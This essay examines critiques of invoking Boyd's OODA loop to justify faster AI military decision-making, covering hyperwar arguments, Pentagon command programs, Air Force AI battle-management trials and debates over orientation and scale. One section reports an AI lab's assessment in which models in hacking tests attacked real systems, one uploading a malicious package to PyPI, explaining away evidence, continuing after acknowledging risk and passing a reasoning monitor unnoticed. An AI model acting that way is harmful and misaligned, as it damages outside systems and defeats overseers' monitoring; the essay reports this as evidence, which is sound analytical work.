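# Critiques of using Boyd's OODA loop to argue for faster AI decisions

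## Boyd's loop and the case that faster AI decisions win

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of decision-making in conflict. Its author, the US Air Force colonel John Boyd (1927–1997), pictured a fight as a contest between two cycles, one on each side. Business schools, trial lawyers and police trainers have since borrowed it. In the last decade military planners and technologists have also used it to argue for AI. Their argument, which starts with Boyd's own slides, is that if the side that finishes its cycle sooner wins, and machines finish sooner than people, then the side that hands more of the cycle to machines should win. Critics answer that Boyd put orientation before speed, that the loop is a poor guide outside air combat, and that machine speed multiplies errors.

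### Boyd and his briefings

Boyd joined the Air Force in 1951, flew briefly at the end of the Korean War, and then spent six years at the Fighter Weapons School, where he wrote the first manual on jet air combat. Later, with the mathematician Tom Christie, he found a way to compare how American and Soviet fighters maneuver at different speeds and altitudes, and he played a large part in designing the F-15 and F-16. He retired in 1975 and began reading military history.

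Boyd presented his theory of conflict in talks. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) for Air University Press, has seen 19 versions of the briefing. The set has 327 slides and took about 15 hours to deliver. Boyd wrote only the combat manual, a few articles and one short essay because, according to Hammond, he never thought the work complete and changed it after every audience. People who quote Boyd are therefore mostly quoting slide headlines that he explained aloud.

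In the simple form of the loop, a pilot sees a glint to the left (observe), judges from training and experience that it is an enemy fighter starting a turn (orient), picks a response (decide) and pulls the aircraft around (act). This changes the situation for both pilots, so each has to observe again. Boyd's fuller 1995 diagram is more complex, with orientation influencing the other phases, but the case for speed mostly relies on the simple loop.

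### The slide on fast transients

The speed claim comes from a slide near the start of *Patterns of Conflict*, the longest of the briefings. Boyd had just described the fighter he wanted, one that can lose and regain energy faster than its opponent while turning inside it. Its pilot can switch abruptly from one maneuver to another and make a pursuer overshoot. Boyd called these switches "fast transients", and on the next slide he turned them into a general rule. He wrote that to win, a side should keep up "a faster tempo or rhythm" than its opponent or, better, get inside the opponent's loop.

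That sentence contains two pieces of advice, one about tempo and one about getting inside the opponent's loop. Tempo is how fast one side completes its cycles compared with the other. Getting inside the loop means acting so that the opponent's picture of events is outdated or confused before the opponent can respond, and speed is only one way to do that.

Boyd reasoned that a side facing a faster and more menacing pattern of action cannot form "mental images or pictures" that agree with it. The faster side's moves look ambiguous, and confusion and disorder follow. Two slides later he described the method as "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time." A side compresses its own time by observing, deciding and maneuvering quickly, and stretches out the adversary's by clouding what the adversary sees and impeding what the adversary does. The aim is to make the adversary overreact to some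 things and underreact to others.

An example with invented numbers shows the timing part of the mechanism. Blue takes 6 minutes to complete a cycle and Red takes 10. Each side looks once, at the start of its cycle, and acts at the end.

| Red looks at minute | Red acts at minute | Blue has acted in between, at minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 and 18 |
| 20 | 30 | 24 |

Every Red move answers a situation that Blue has already changed, because Red takes 10 minutes to respond and Blue moves every 6. Red disrupts Blue less often, since its moves at minutes 10 and 20 fall in the middle of only two of Blue's five cycles. Machines that decide in seconds are attractive because they could widen this gap. If Blue's cycle took one minute, Blue would make nine moves before Red made its first, and Red could disrupt at most one Blue cycle in ten.

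The arithmetic shows only that Red's picture is out of date. This hurts Red only if Blue's moves changed something Red was counting on. Boyd's aim was to confuse the opponent, which takes more than an outdated picture.

### From the cockpit to hyperwar

Boyd was thinking of pilots and commanders, but John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, applied his idea to machines in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They used the word "hyperwar" for conflict in which human decision-making has almost vanished from the OODA loop, so that a full cycle takes next to no time. Their argument is as much about the number of decisions as their speed. People tire and can attend to only a few things at once, while software can be copied, so an automated force could make thousands of decisions in parallel. Allen and Husain expected the tactical cycle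 to shrink to fractions of a second and "the decisive edge" to go to the side that could carry out more autonomous decisions and actions at the same time.

The two advocates illustrated their argument clearly with a fictional story, though the story proves nothing. In January 2018, a swarm of drones wrecks an American destroyer whose crew cannot react fast enough. In May 2027, another destroyer faces a similar attack. Its software blocks the opening cyberattack within microseconds, predicts a larger attack and alerts the crew. On the captain's order, it then fights the swarm with its own drones. The captain later realizes that nearly every step that needed a human had put the ship at risk.

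Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, explicitly linked hyperwar to Boyd. He broke the loop into tasks of perception, decision and action, and argued that machines were overtaking people at each, citing an AI pilot's win in a simulated dogfight as part of his evidence. He concluded that a small drone force under AI control could "always" outmaneuver a much larger conventional one, and that an enemy with a much slower loop could not respond at all. A simulated dogfight and some trends are weak support for "always", and Husain has a commercial interest in the argument because his company sells AI.

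The Pentagon adopted a more cautious version. Its plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), is to connect the sensors of all the armed services in a single network. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022), officials expect future wars to demand decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the existing process takes days. In its *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), the Department of Defense promised a force that can "act inside an adversary's decision cycle", which is Boyd's idea, though it doesn't name him. It said that AI would help speed up the commander's own cycle. It also wanted bundles of authority approved in advance and triggered by events. Otherwise, waiting for permission would use up the time the software had saved.

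Congress's auditors at the GAO (2025) found that six years into building the network, the services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon wants more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027 for its joint command software, up from about $240 million the year before. That effort increasingly centers on a platform called Maven Smart System.

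On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. One of its headings is "Speed Wins". Hegseth told commanders to manage cycle time and adoption rates "as decisive variables" and to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment." He ordered monthly reports on deployment speed and operational cycle time for seven flagship projects, and he wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

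Much of this concerns how fast the department buys and updates software, not how fast a commander decides under fire. When Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates", a line quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he was introducing the deployment metrics. He does not mention Boyd or the loop in the strategy. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, does involve both kinds of speed. It applies AI agents to everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that the department launched it in June 2026. It turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds and leaves the choice of targets to people.

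### The best evidence for speed

Missile defense is the strongest case for faster decisions, because the missile's speed and the distance at which it is detected limit the time to respond. For example, a missile flying at 700 meters a second that a ship's radar first detects 28 kilometers away would arrive in 40 seconds. In that time the crew has to recognize it, choose a weapon, fire, and fire again if the first shot misses. Against a dozen missiles at once, people cannot keep up. Navies accepted this long before the current wave of AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic.

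Guns that fire quickly already exist, but knowing what is coming is harder, and newer efforts aim at that part of the problem. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported in September that the Pentagon is looking for AI to identify space and missile threats and reduce confusion in missile defense.

Missile defense is a very strong case for automation, but it gives almost no support to Boyd's theory, which depends on confusing an opponent's picture of events. A missile in its final seconds has no such picture. The defender has to act before a fixed deadline, and any speed beyond that allows another shot or two. This does not show that the faster of two thinking opponents wins.

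Jamming is another good reason to let machines decide. Allen and Husain pointed out in 2017 that remotely piloted drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can cut. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have since fielded drones that lock on to a target by camera and fly the last stretch alone. When jamming cuts off the pilot, onboard software can still complete the cycle. This advantage comes from making the decision on board, so it would remain even if the software were slower than the pilot.

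Most planners, though, want AI to help a headquarters plan faster. The best evidence on this comes from a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas, run by a battle laboratory that belongs to Nellis Air Force Base. The Air Force calls them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint gives software teams two weeks to build a tool for a single function in the command process.

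In the second trial, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team worked on choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes simulated runs of 45 minutes in which battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, used the tools and told the developers what was wrong with them. The organizers then compared crews working alone with crews using the software. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

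The third trial, in September 2025, was more ambitious. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole plans, called courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley reports the results for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Trial | People alone | AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025: matching weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rates roughly equal, according to the Air Force |
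| September 2025: full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% of human options usable, 97% for the best tool |

The July times come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The article reports a 400-fold speed-up in time per option, while Claude's figures give a 120-fold speed-up in time to finish the job. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop the speed-up was sixteen-fold. Any citation of a single multiple from these trials should state what it measures. Claude also said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. A hurried officer could easily miss the mistakes, which Claude described as subtle, such as overlooking the right kind of sensor for the weather.

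The September result is the stronger one, and its 97 percent figure matters more than its speed because it suggests that a faster plan need not be a worse one. Ohlund gave many caveats, however, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance beforehand, and the "under one minute" figure excludes that work. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

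Ohlund's team also counts 13 steps in building an executable plan, of which generating courses of action is one. If, for illustration, all the steps took equal time, doing this one instantly would shorten the whole process by about 8 percent. The real share could be much larger, but making one step 19 times faster would still increase the overall tempo by much less than that.

A follow-up in May 2026 chained three functions: identifying what is out there, matching weapons to it, and generating courses of action. One captain said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. This is one officer's impression, given before the data analysis was finished, but it is probably the most realistic of these figures because it covers people and several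 tools working through a longer stretch of the process. A fivefold gain would still be very large in the Red and Blue example.

The published results of all these trials cover speed, quantity and quality of options, but not whether the faster staff then beat an enemy who was adapting to them. Ohlund seems to want more than speed. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that, after a later sprint, Ohlund said the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time" and that the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

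### The claim in a form that can fail

If the speed case is right, a force with a shorter AI-assisted cycle, timed from observation to action, should win more often than it loses against a force equal in numbers, weapons and information. Its advantage should grow as the gap between the cycles widens. If Boyd's mechanism produces the wins, the slower side's commanders should also have a measurably worse picture of the fight as it goes on.

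## The objection that Boyd put orientation before speed

The people who object most to reading Boyd as an advocate of speed are often his admirers. They say the loop depends above all on orientation, the mental picture people use to interpret what they observe, and that a side with a bad picture gains nothing by acting on it sooner. If they are right, an AI that shortens the loop but worsens the picture could leave the side using it worse off.

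### The 1995 diagram

Boyd discussed the loop for about twenty years before he published a drawing of it. In early 1995 he mailed a pencil draft to Chet Richards, a longtime associate, and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. Richards recalls in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* that they argued mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box. In the end Boyd connected everything in the box to everything else.

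The finished sketch of the OODA loop appears in Boyd's *The Essence of Winning & Losing* (1995). Orientation has five parts: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that take these apart and recombine them. Because the parts are all connected, past experience affects how someone interprets a new report, and the report may change what they think that experience taught them.

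Several paths link orientation to the other phases. The pilot who sees a glint to the left can illustrate them.

| Path | Where it runs | In the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Observation to orientation to decision to action | The pilot sees the glint, takes it for an enemy fighter, picks a turn and makes it |
| Feedback | Decision and action back to observation | The turn changes what the pilot sees next |
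| Implicit guidance and control | Orientation to observation | The pilot was already watching the left, expecting an attack from there |
| Implicit guidance and control | Orientation to action | The pilot's hands start the turn before any conscious choice |

The last path bypasses the decision step. It complicates the admirers' objection because it is also Boyd's best explanation of where speed comes from. A pilot who turns by trained reflex will beat one who has to decide to turn, however quickly he decides. Boyd called the stock of such ready responses an "implicit repertoire", and Richards thinks Boyd drew the diagram mainly to explain how people build and expand one.

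The path back to observation is the dangerous one because a wrong picture affects what people look at, so the evidence that would correct it may never reach them. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) quotes an unnamed defense expert on how this happens with modern sensors: "we task our systems based on what we have already analysed". Analysts then study what they already believe they need to know.

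### How a picture goes bad

In his 1976 essay *Destruction and Creation*, Boyd explained how to repair a faulty picture of the world. He argued that people use concepts to represent reality, and that once a concept works, they stop looking for alternatives and start refining it. As their observations become more precise, some no longer fit the concept, and refining it further from within makes the mismatch worse.

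Boyd's remedy is to break existing concepts into pieces, look for links between pieces from different concepts, and build a new concept from them. The person doing this then checks that the new concept is consistent with its parts and matches what people observe, keeps whatever passes, and repeats the process. Boyd's later example was a snowmobile, which a person could invent by combining a skier's skis, a boat's motor, a bicycle's handlebars, and a toy tank's treads.

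The essay cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics as support. These are analogies at best, since results in mathematics and physics don't prove anything about military organizations. The essay's practical claim is that people who only refine a working model will be slow to notice when it stops working, and this claim doesn't need the analogies. The same could happen to software if engineers keep training a model on one kind of data, since this is also fine-tuning in Boyd's sense of refining an existing model.

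### How fair the charge of misreading is

Frans Osinga, a Dutch officer and scholar, makes the fullest case that treating the OODA loop as an argument for speed misses the point. Extracts from his book *Science, Strategy and War* appear in a post on a computer-security blog, *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed*. Osinga reads the loop as a model of how organisms adapt. A side may react very fast and still be surprised repeatedly, which means it has learned nothing from its own observations. He also argues that relative tempo and variety of rhythm are what count, because an opponent can learn to recognize a steady pattern. On that view, always answering in eight seconds would be a weakness in a machine, because an opponent could learn to expect it.

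Chuck Spinney, another close associate of Boyd's, gave an example in a 2015 note that Richards republished. Side B has the faster loop, but side A spends months convincing B that an attack will come somewhere other than where A plans to strike, and A can check whether B believes it. When A strikes, B rushes in the wrong direction, and its speed only adds to the confusion. Spinney compared this to D-Day, before which the Allies faked preparations for a landing at Calais and read German codes to see whether the trick was working. In his view, the Allies kept the initiative even though their tactical loops were slower than the Germans'.

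The example supports the objection less than it seems to. Larry Kummer, a blogger who replied to Spinney's note, sees little evidence that the deception changed German deployments much. He puts more weight on Hitler's strange command system, in which the generals had to ask permission to move the tanks and Hitler heard of the request only around noon. If Kummer is right, a slow decision partly explains the outcome of D-Day. Spinney also says that A had the "quicker" loop because A controlled the pace of events. By that definition, having the quicker loop is close to winning, so nobody could use it to predict who will win.

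Boyd's own words also offer a good defense of the speed reading. He recommended a faster tempo on his slide about fast transients. Osinga concedes that the speed reading is "not incorrect" and that Boyd often suggested it. Richards counted 319 slides that Boyd made before 1995 and found that only five use the term "OODA loop" without "inside" or a similar word before it, and none defines it. According to Richards, Boyd was still describing a linear sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting in 1989, so an officer who heard him speak in the 1980s could reasonably have understood the loop as a simple cycle.

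But orientation was already important to Boyd before 1995. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, quotes him writing in 1987 that orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". In the same year, Boyd wrote that cycles take longer at higher levels of an organization, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm above.

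The charge of misreading Boyd is therefore only partly right. Boyd wanted speed, and he thought orientation determined whether speed would help. The Pentagon's promise to act inside an adversary's decision cycle is compatible with that. Hegseth's "Speed Wins" isn't a misreading of Boyd, because the strategy never cites him. The charge fits Husain best, because his version of the loop has no separate step for orientation, which makes it much easier to argue that machines are overtaking people at every stage.

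### Whether software can orient

The objection also depends on machines lacking the orientation that Boyd valued, and Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at Aberdeen, argues that they do lack it. Machine learning finds regularities in past data, he says, but war seldom repeats itself. There are almost no data on nuclear war, so developers would have to train on simulations. Enemies also react and often try to change the rules, which stay fixed in games such as StarCraft. People can reason from a few odd clues to the best explanation and can notice when their own thinking has gone wrong. Johnson concludes that software can help with observation and routine work but that commanders still have to supply the orientation.

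He limits this to "narrow" AI, which is built for particular tasks. He grants that a general AI could complete the whole loop and outwit any human opponent. His comparison is a little unfair to machines because it sets their actual faults against the "genius" that Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, looked for in a great commander, and most headquarters have no such commander.

Raska raises a different concern, which would apply even if the software were very good. When several opaque models each reinterpret the same events, a commander may be unable to tell where a conclusion came from or when to doubt it, a problem he calls a "digital fog of war". Boyd wanted to confuse the enemy, but an enemy could feed the models false data and add to the confusion on the commander's own side. Raska therefore wants commanders to be able to question and override the models' outputs. He admits that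 fully AI-driven loops are still largely theoretical.

In 2022, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay drew a more useful distinction, between prediction and judgment, which Johnson builds on. Prediction means filling in missing information from available information, and judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. AI makes prediction easier, so there are more predictions to act on, and good judgment becomes more valuable.

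Suppose software puts the chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher at 90 percent, and otherwise it is a bus. If the commander considers hitting a bus five times as bad as letting a launcher escape, firing makes sense when the chance is above 5/6, or about 83 percent, so the commander fires. If hitting a bus is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 95 percent, and the commander waits. Better software can change the 90 percent estimate, but more information about the vehicle can't determine how much worse it is to hit a bus than to let a launcher escape.

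Boyd's orientation box includes both recognizing the vehicle and the culture that makes a busload of people matter so much. Machines could take over much of the recognizing without taking over the rest.

A defender of AI could go further and argue that a trained network has an orientation, in Boyd's terms, and relies heavily on implicit guidance and control. Its training data gives it something like previous experience, and it can go from input to output without a separate decision, much as a practiced pilot does. But it may lack the ability to break up its orientation when the world changes.

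### Evidence from newer systems

Johnson published in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and AI has changed a great deal since. Recent results on forecasting, hacking tests and office work are relevant to his claim. None of the researchers set out to test Boyd's ideas, so the connection to orientation is an inference.

Recent forecasting results count against Johnson's argument. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and machines predict real events. No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still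 beat every individual bot. The questions concern events that had not happened when the models were trained, so the models can't simply look up a pattern that fits. Forming a sound view of a new situation is a large part of orientation, and machines can now do it about as well as experts.

Forecasting is easier in a contest, however, because someone else has chosen the question and fixed what will count as an answer, and usually nobody is trying to fool the forecaster. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event would make another, among the things still to be tested. Commanders need this kind of forecast because choosing a course of action means betting on its effect, for example that the enemy will withdraw if a force takes the bridge.

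The evidence for Johnson's view comes from a September 2026 assessment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Four of its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly came across signs that its surroundings were real and explained them away in its written reasoning. Another model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet.

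When Anthropic then showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model could evidently recognize the signs, but not after hours of work under the wrong assumption, which looks a lot like orientation shaping observation. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools would also have missed the incident, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted it. Raska's fog would spread the same way, with one system passing its wrong picture to the next.

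Mythos 5's mistaken picture of its situation may not fully explain its behavior. When researchers edited the record to make the real internet more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic therefore blames recklessness as well as biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, while two later models did so about 30 percent of the time.

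Ordinary office work shows a milder form of the problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. In *Destruction and Creation*, Boyd argues for nearly the opposite, a willingness to discard a first attempt that seems to work. This weakness may not last, since the best average score rose from 65 percent in the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), to 82 percent in November.

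Johnson's claim now looks too broad. AI can interpret a new situation well when someone asks it a clear question. It is less reliable at abandoning an interpretation partway through a long task, which an enemy's deception would require. People are bad at this too. To settle the matter, researchers could give experienced staff officers and current models the same deceptive scenario and compare how soon each group recognizes the deception.

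### Two proposals to amend Boyd

In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) accept that speed and orientation both matter, and propose adding synchronization to Boyd's account. By this they mean keeping decisions aligned with events that keep changing while a headquarters works. Their subject is the contest over what people believe. Opinions and rumors shift during a staff's decision cycle, so a snapshot taken at the start may be out of date by the end. Slowing down to be careful also fails if the opportunity closes in the meantime.

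*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* proposes a remedy in which machines observe, orient and act continuously within limits that people set, while people keep the decision. This protects accountability but fits poorly with Boyd's diagram, where orientation shapes the decision and can bypass it. An officer who approves a choice based on a machine's picture of the situation has kept the less important step. The paper does call for people to supervise the machine's orientation throughout, but it offers no test of whether anyone can question a picture that changes faster than a person can read it.

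*Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (Smith, 2026) is closer to Boyd's 1976 essay. Brandt Smith, a psychologist writing in *Small Wars Journal*, imagines a unit whose AI-assisted targeting works well at first. Confidence grows and people ask fewer questions. When the strikes stop producing results, the analysts adjust thresholds and collect more data, but nobody asks whether the pattern they are tracking still exists. With faster cycles, the unit carries out more strikes based on the old assumption before anyone questions it. Smith's simple simulation shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

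He recommends holding a review after a success rather than after a failure. The staff would write down their current reading of the situation and at least one rival reading, and say what would prove each wrong. Smith suggests using AI to produce some of the rivals, so that its speed helps with orientation. The tools in the Air Force's Las Vegas trials answered problems that the organizers had already defined, so those trials did not measure orientation.

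## The objection that the loop is overrated outside air combat

Boyd's admirers mostly blame his readers for the cult of speed, but other critics blame Boyd himself. They think he took a good description of a duel between two pilots and applied it to armies, headquarters and whole wars, where it fits badly. This matters for AI because Allen, Husain and the Pentagon's planners all want fast machines for much more than air combat. If the critics are right, speed would help less in a headquarters than in a dogfight, even if the software interpreted events perfectly.

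### Whether armies have loops

Jim Storr, a British officer, denies that armies have such a loop at all, concluding, "There is no OODA loop." *Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards 2020) cites his argument as quoted by Osinga. Storr calculated that an army division takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and apparently another 24 to carry it out, so its loop should last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster than that. His explanation is that soldiers observe, orient and act all the time but make decisions only now and then.

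Richards replies that Boyd never drew the loop Storr refuted. In Boyd's 1995 diagram, orientation can trigger action at any moment, so a division can move while its staff are still planning. This reply defends the diagram well, but not the simple sequence in Boyd's earlier briefings.

The answer also weakens the case for speed. If a division observes, orients and acts continuously, it has no single cycle time, so nobody can say how much software has shortened it. The Air Force could time its crews in Las Vegas because the organizers gave them a problem and waited for a plan.

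### Boyd's history

Boyd drew on military history, especially the German campaigns of the Second World War, to extend his idea from aircraft to armies. The Australian author Stephen Robinson disputes Boyd's version of that history in *The Blind Strategist* (2021). He argues that Boyd trusted German generals who flattered themselves in their memoirs, and the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart, who claimed credit for blitzkrieg. In 1979 and 1980 Boyd and his circle questioned two of the generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, whose answers contradicted many of the group's assumptions. Robinson says that Boyd ignored those answers and misled his later audiences.

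Brown (2021), a Marine officer who has worked through Boyd's papers, shows in *Opportunity Lost* that the charge of deceit fails. Brown points out that Robinson relies on a 1978 version of *Patterns of Conflict*, from before the generals spoke. The archive holds 33 versions of the slides, several of them later than that one. Around 1986, Boyd told congressional staffers that Liddell Hart's book was "a lot of garbage". In a 1989 recording, Boyd names Liddell Hart six times, Sun Tzu 37 times and Clausewitz 46 times.

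But Brown also calls the historical chapters the strongest part of Robinson's book, *The Blind Strategist*, and he gives no example of Boyd changing his account of the Germans after hearing Balck and Mellenthin. Mark Peters, who reviewed the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thinks it damages Boyd as a historian rather than as a strategic thinker. The two are hard to separate here because, if the German victories didn't come from tempo, Boyd loses some of his best evidence that tempo wins on land.

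Greenwood and Hoffman's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* cites James Hasik's 2013 article, *Beyond the Briefing*, for the view that Boyd's cockpit experience is hard to scale up to campaigns and strategy. Greenwood and Hoffman, both retired Marine officers, answer Hasik and Robinson together. Citing Osinga, they grant that Boyd was not a professional historian and chose his cases with some bias, but they still think he offers better ways of thinking about war than anyone else in two generations, especially at the tactical level. By singling out the tactical level, they concede much of Hasik's point about scale.

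### The F-86 and the MiG-15

Futures Garden's *OODA Loop* tells the popular story of where the idea began. In Korea the American F-86 shot down Soviet-built MiG-15s at a ratio of 10 to 1, although the MiG climbed faster, turned better and flew higher. On this account, the F-86 won because its bubble canopy let the pilot see more and its hydraulic controls let him switch maneuvers sooner.

The ratio rests on wartime American claims of 792 MiGs shot down for 78 F-86s lost, and it has not held up. In 2008 the RAND analysts John Stillion and Scott Perdue, drawing on newer scholarship, put it at about 1.8 to 1 overall and nearer 1.3 to 1 against MiGs with Soviet pilots. That leaves much less for the canopy and controls to explain. The gap between the two figures also suggests that the pilots mattered, since the canopy and controls were the same whoever flew the MiG. Many of the Soviets had fought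 in the Second World War, while many Chinese and North Korean pilots were new to jets. Boyd's diagram includes previous experience in orientation, so the revision weakens the reading of the loop as being about speed more than it weakens his later theory.

Boyd denied that the loop came from Korea. Brown (2018), in *A New Conception of War*, prints Boyd's handwritten notes on a critique by Roger Spiller, a historian at the Army's staff college. Boyd wrote that the loop came from anomalies in the flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototype fighters of the early 1970s. Spiller had also heard of classified information that might undermine the Korean data. Boyd identified it as University of Chicago work and had told Spiller that it did not affect his view.

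Tracing the loop to prototype fighters in the 1970s doesn't answer Spiller's main complaint, because the idea still comes from fighter aircraft. Spiller thought that air combat has almost none of the friction of war on land, where orders go astray and units get lost. He also used Boyd's idea that orientation colors what people see to argue that years of thinking about air combat had colored how Boyd saw war. Boyd replied in the margin that air combat is "a great deal more involved" than Spiller supposed, and that Spiller had the wrong aircraft.

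### AI in the dogfight

If a faster loop wins anywhere, it should win in air combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which AI pilots from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16s. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. But the two sides fought with guns only, and the simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position and movement. Much of the observation and orientation was already done, because the AI didn't have to find an enemy, identify it or work out its intentions.

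Some of a machine's advantage in air combat has little to do with decisions. Ved Shinde, in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026), cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre on simulated AI pilots that can make maneuvers no human body could withstand. Such a pilot may win by turning harder, even if it decides no faster than its opponent.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, closing to within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout. When the agencies announced the flights in April 2024, they did not say who won, so the public record shows that AI can fly close combat in a real jet, but not that it beats human pilots. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical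 software. Much of the progress therefore came from people revising the software between flights, which is a far slower cycle than the one in the cockpit.

### From a duel to a strategy

Even a clear win in air combat would not show how far the result applies to rivalries between states, which usually lack several features of a dogfight.

| | Dogfight | Rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | Two | Many, including bystanders who may join in |
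| Goal | Shoot down the other aircraft | Several goals, which leaders may dispute or change |
| Feedback | Within seconds | Often after months or years, and hard to read |
| End | One aircraft falls or flees | Often no definite end |

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, applies this doubt to military AI. He argues that talk of outpacing an enemy's loop encourages leaders to assume that the enemy thinks as they do and has similar information, and distracts them from whether a decision is good and well timed. He also doubts that the loop scales beyond a single pilot. When many people work in loops of different lengths, the loops depend on one another, and a bad report in one can spoil decisions in others.

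POGO's *Why The OODA Loop Is Forever* responds to the problem of scale by arguing that the loop is the action cycle of a system, not of a person. Systems do act, but treating a whole command as one loop hides which part of it is late. Some of Daniels's technical complaints are out of date, such as his claim that AI can recognize images only under narrow conditions, but his three conceptual objections would apply even to perfect software.

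In *The Weakness of OODA*, M. L. Cavanaugh (2021), a US Army officer, argues more bluntly against the loop as strategy. He observes that autocracies can usually move first, and says that if speed were decisive, North Korea would get whatever it wanted from the West. This is a poor test, because North Korea is far weaker than the West, and the argument for speed is about forces that are otherwise equal.

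Cavanaugh's better point is about what he calls the second opponent. A side may beat its enemy so fast that it provokes another, as Napoleon's victories led other states to ally against France. Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, describes a more recent case in The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2020). In 1950 General Douglas MacArthur rushed his forces into North Korea and drew China into the war. A loop that models only two sides would leave China out until it attacked.

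Luft writes about timing, and borrows from boxing the idea of the "half-beat", the instant after one punch has landed and before the next has started, when a fighter is most exposed. A boxer can catch his opponent mid-move by setting a slow rhythm and suddenly breaking it, whereas throwing punches as fast as he can makes him lose touch with what his opponent is doing. Luft's modern example is the September 2019 drone attack that briefly knocked out half of Saudi Aramco's oil production. He suggests that its timing, shortly before the company sold shares to the public, did as much damage as the drones.

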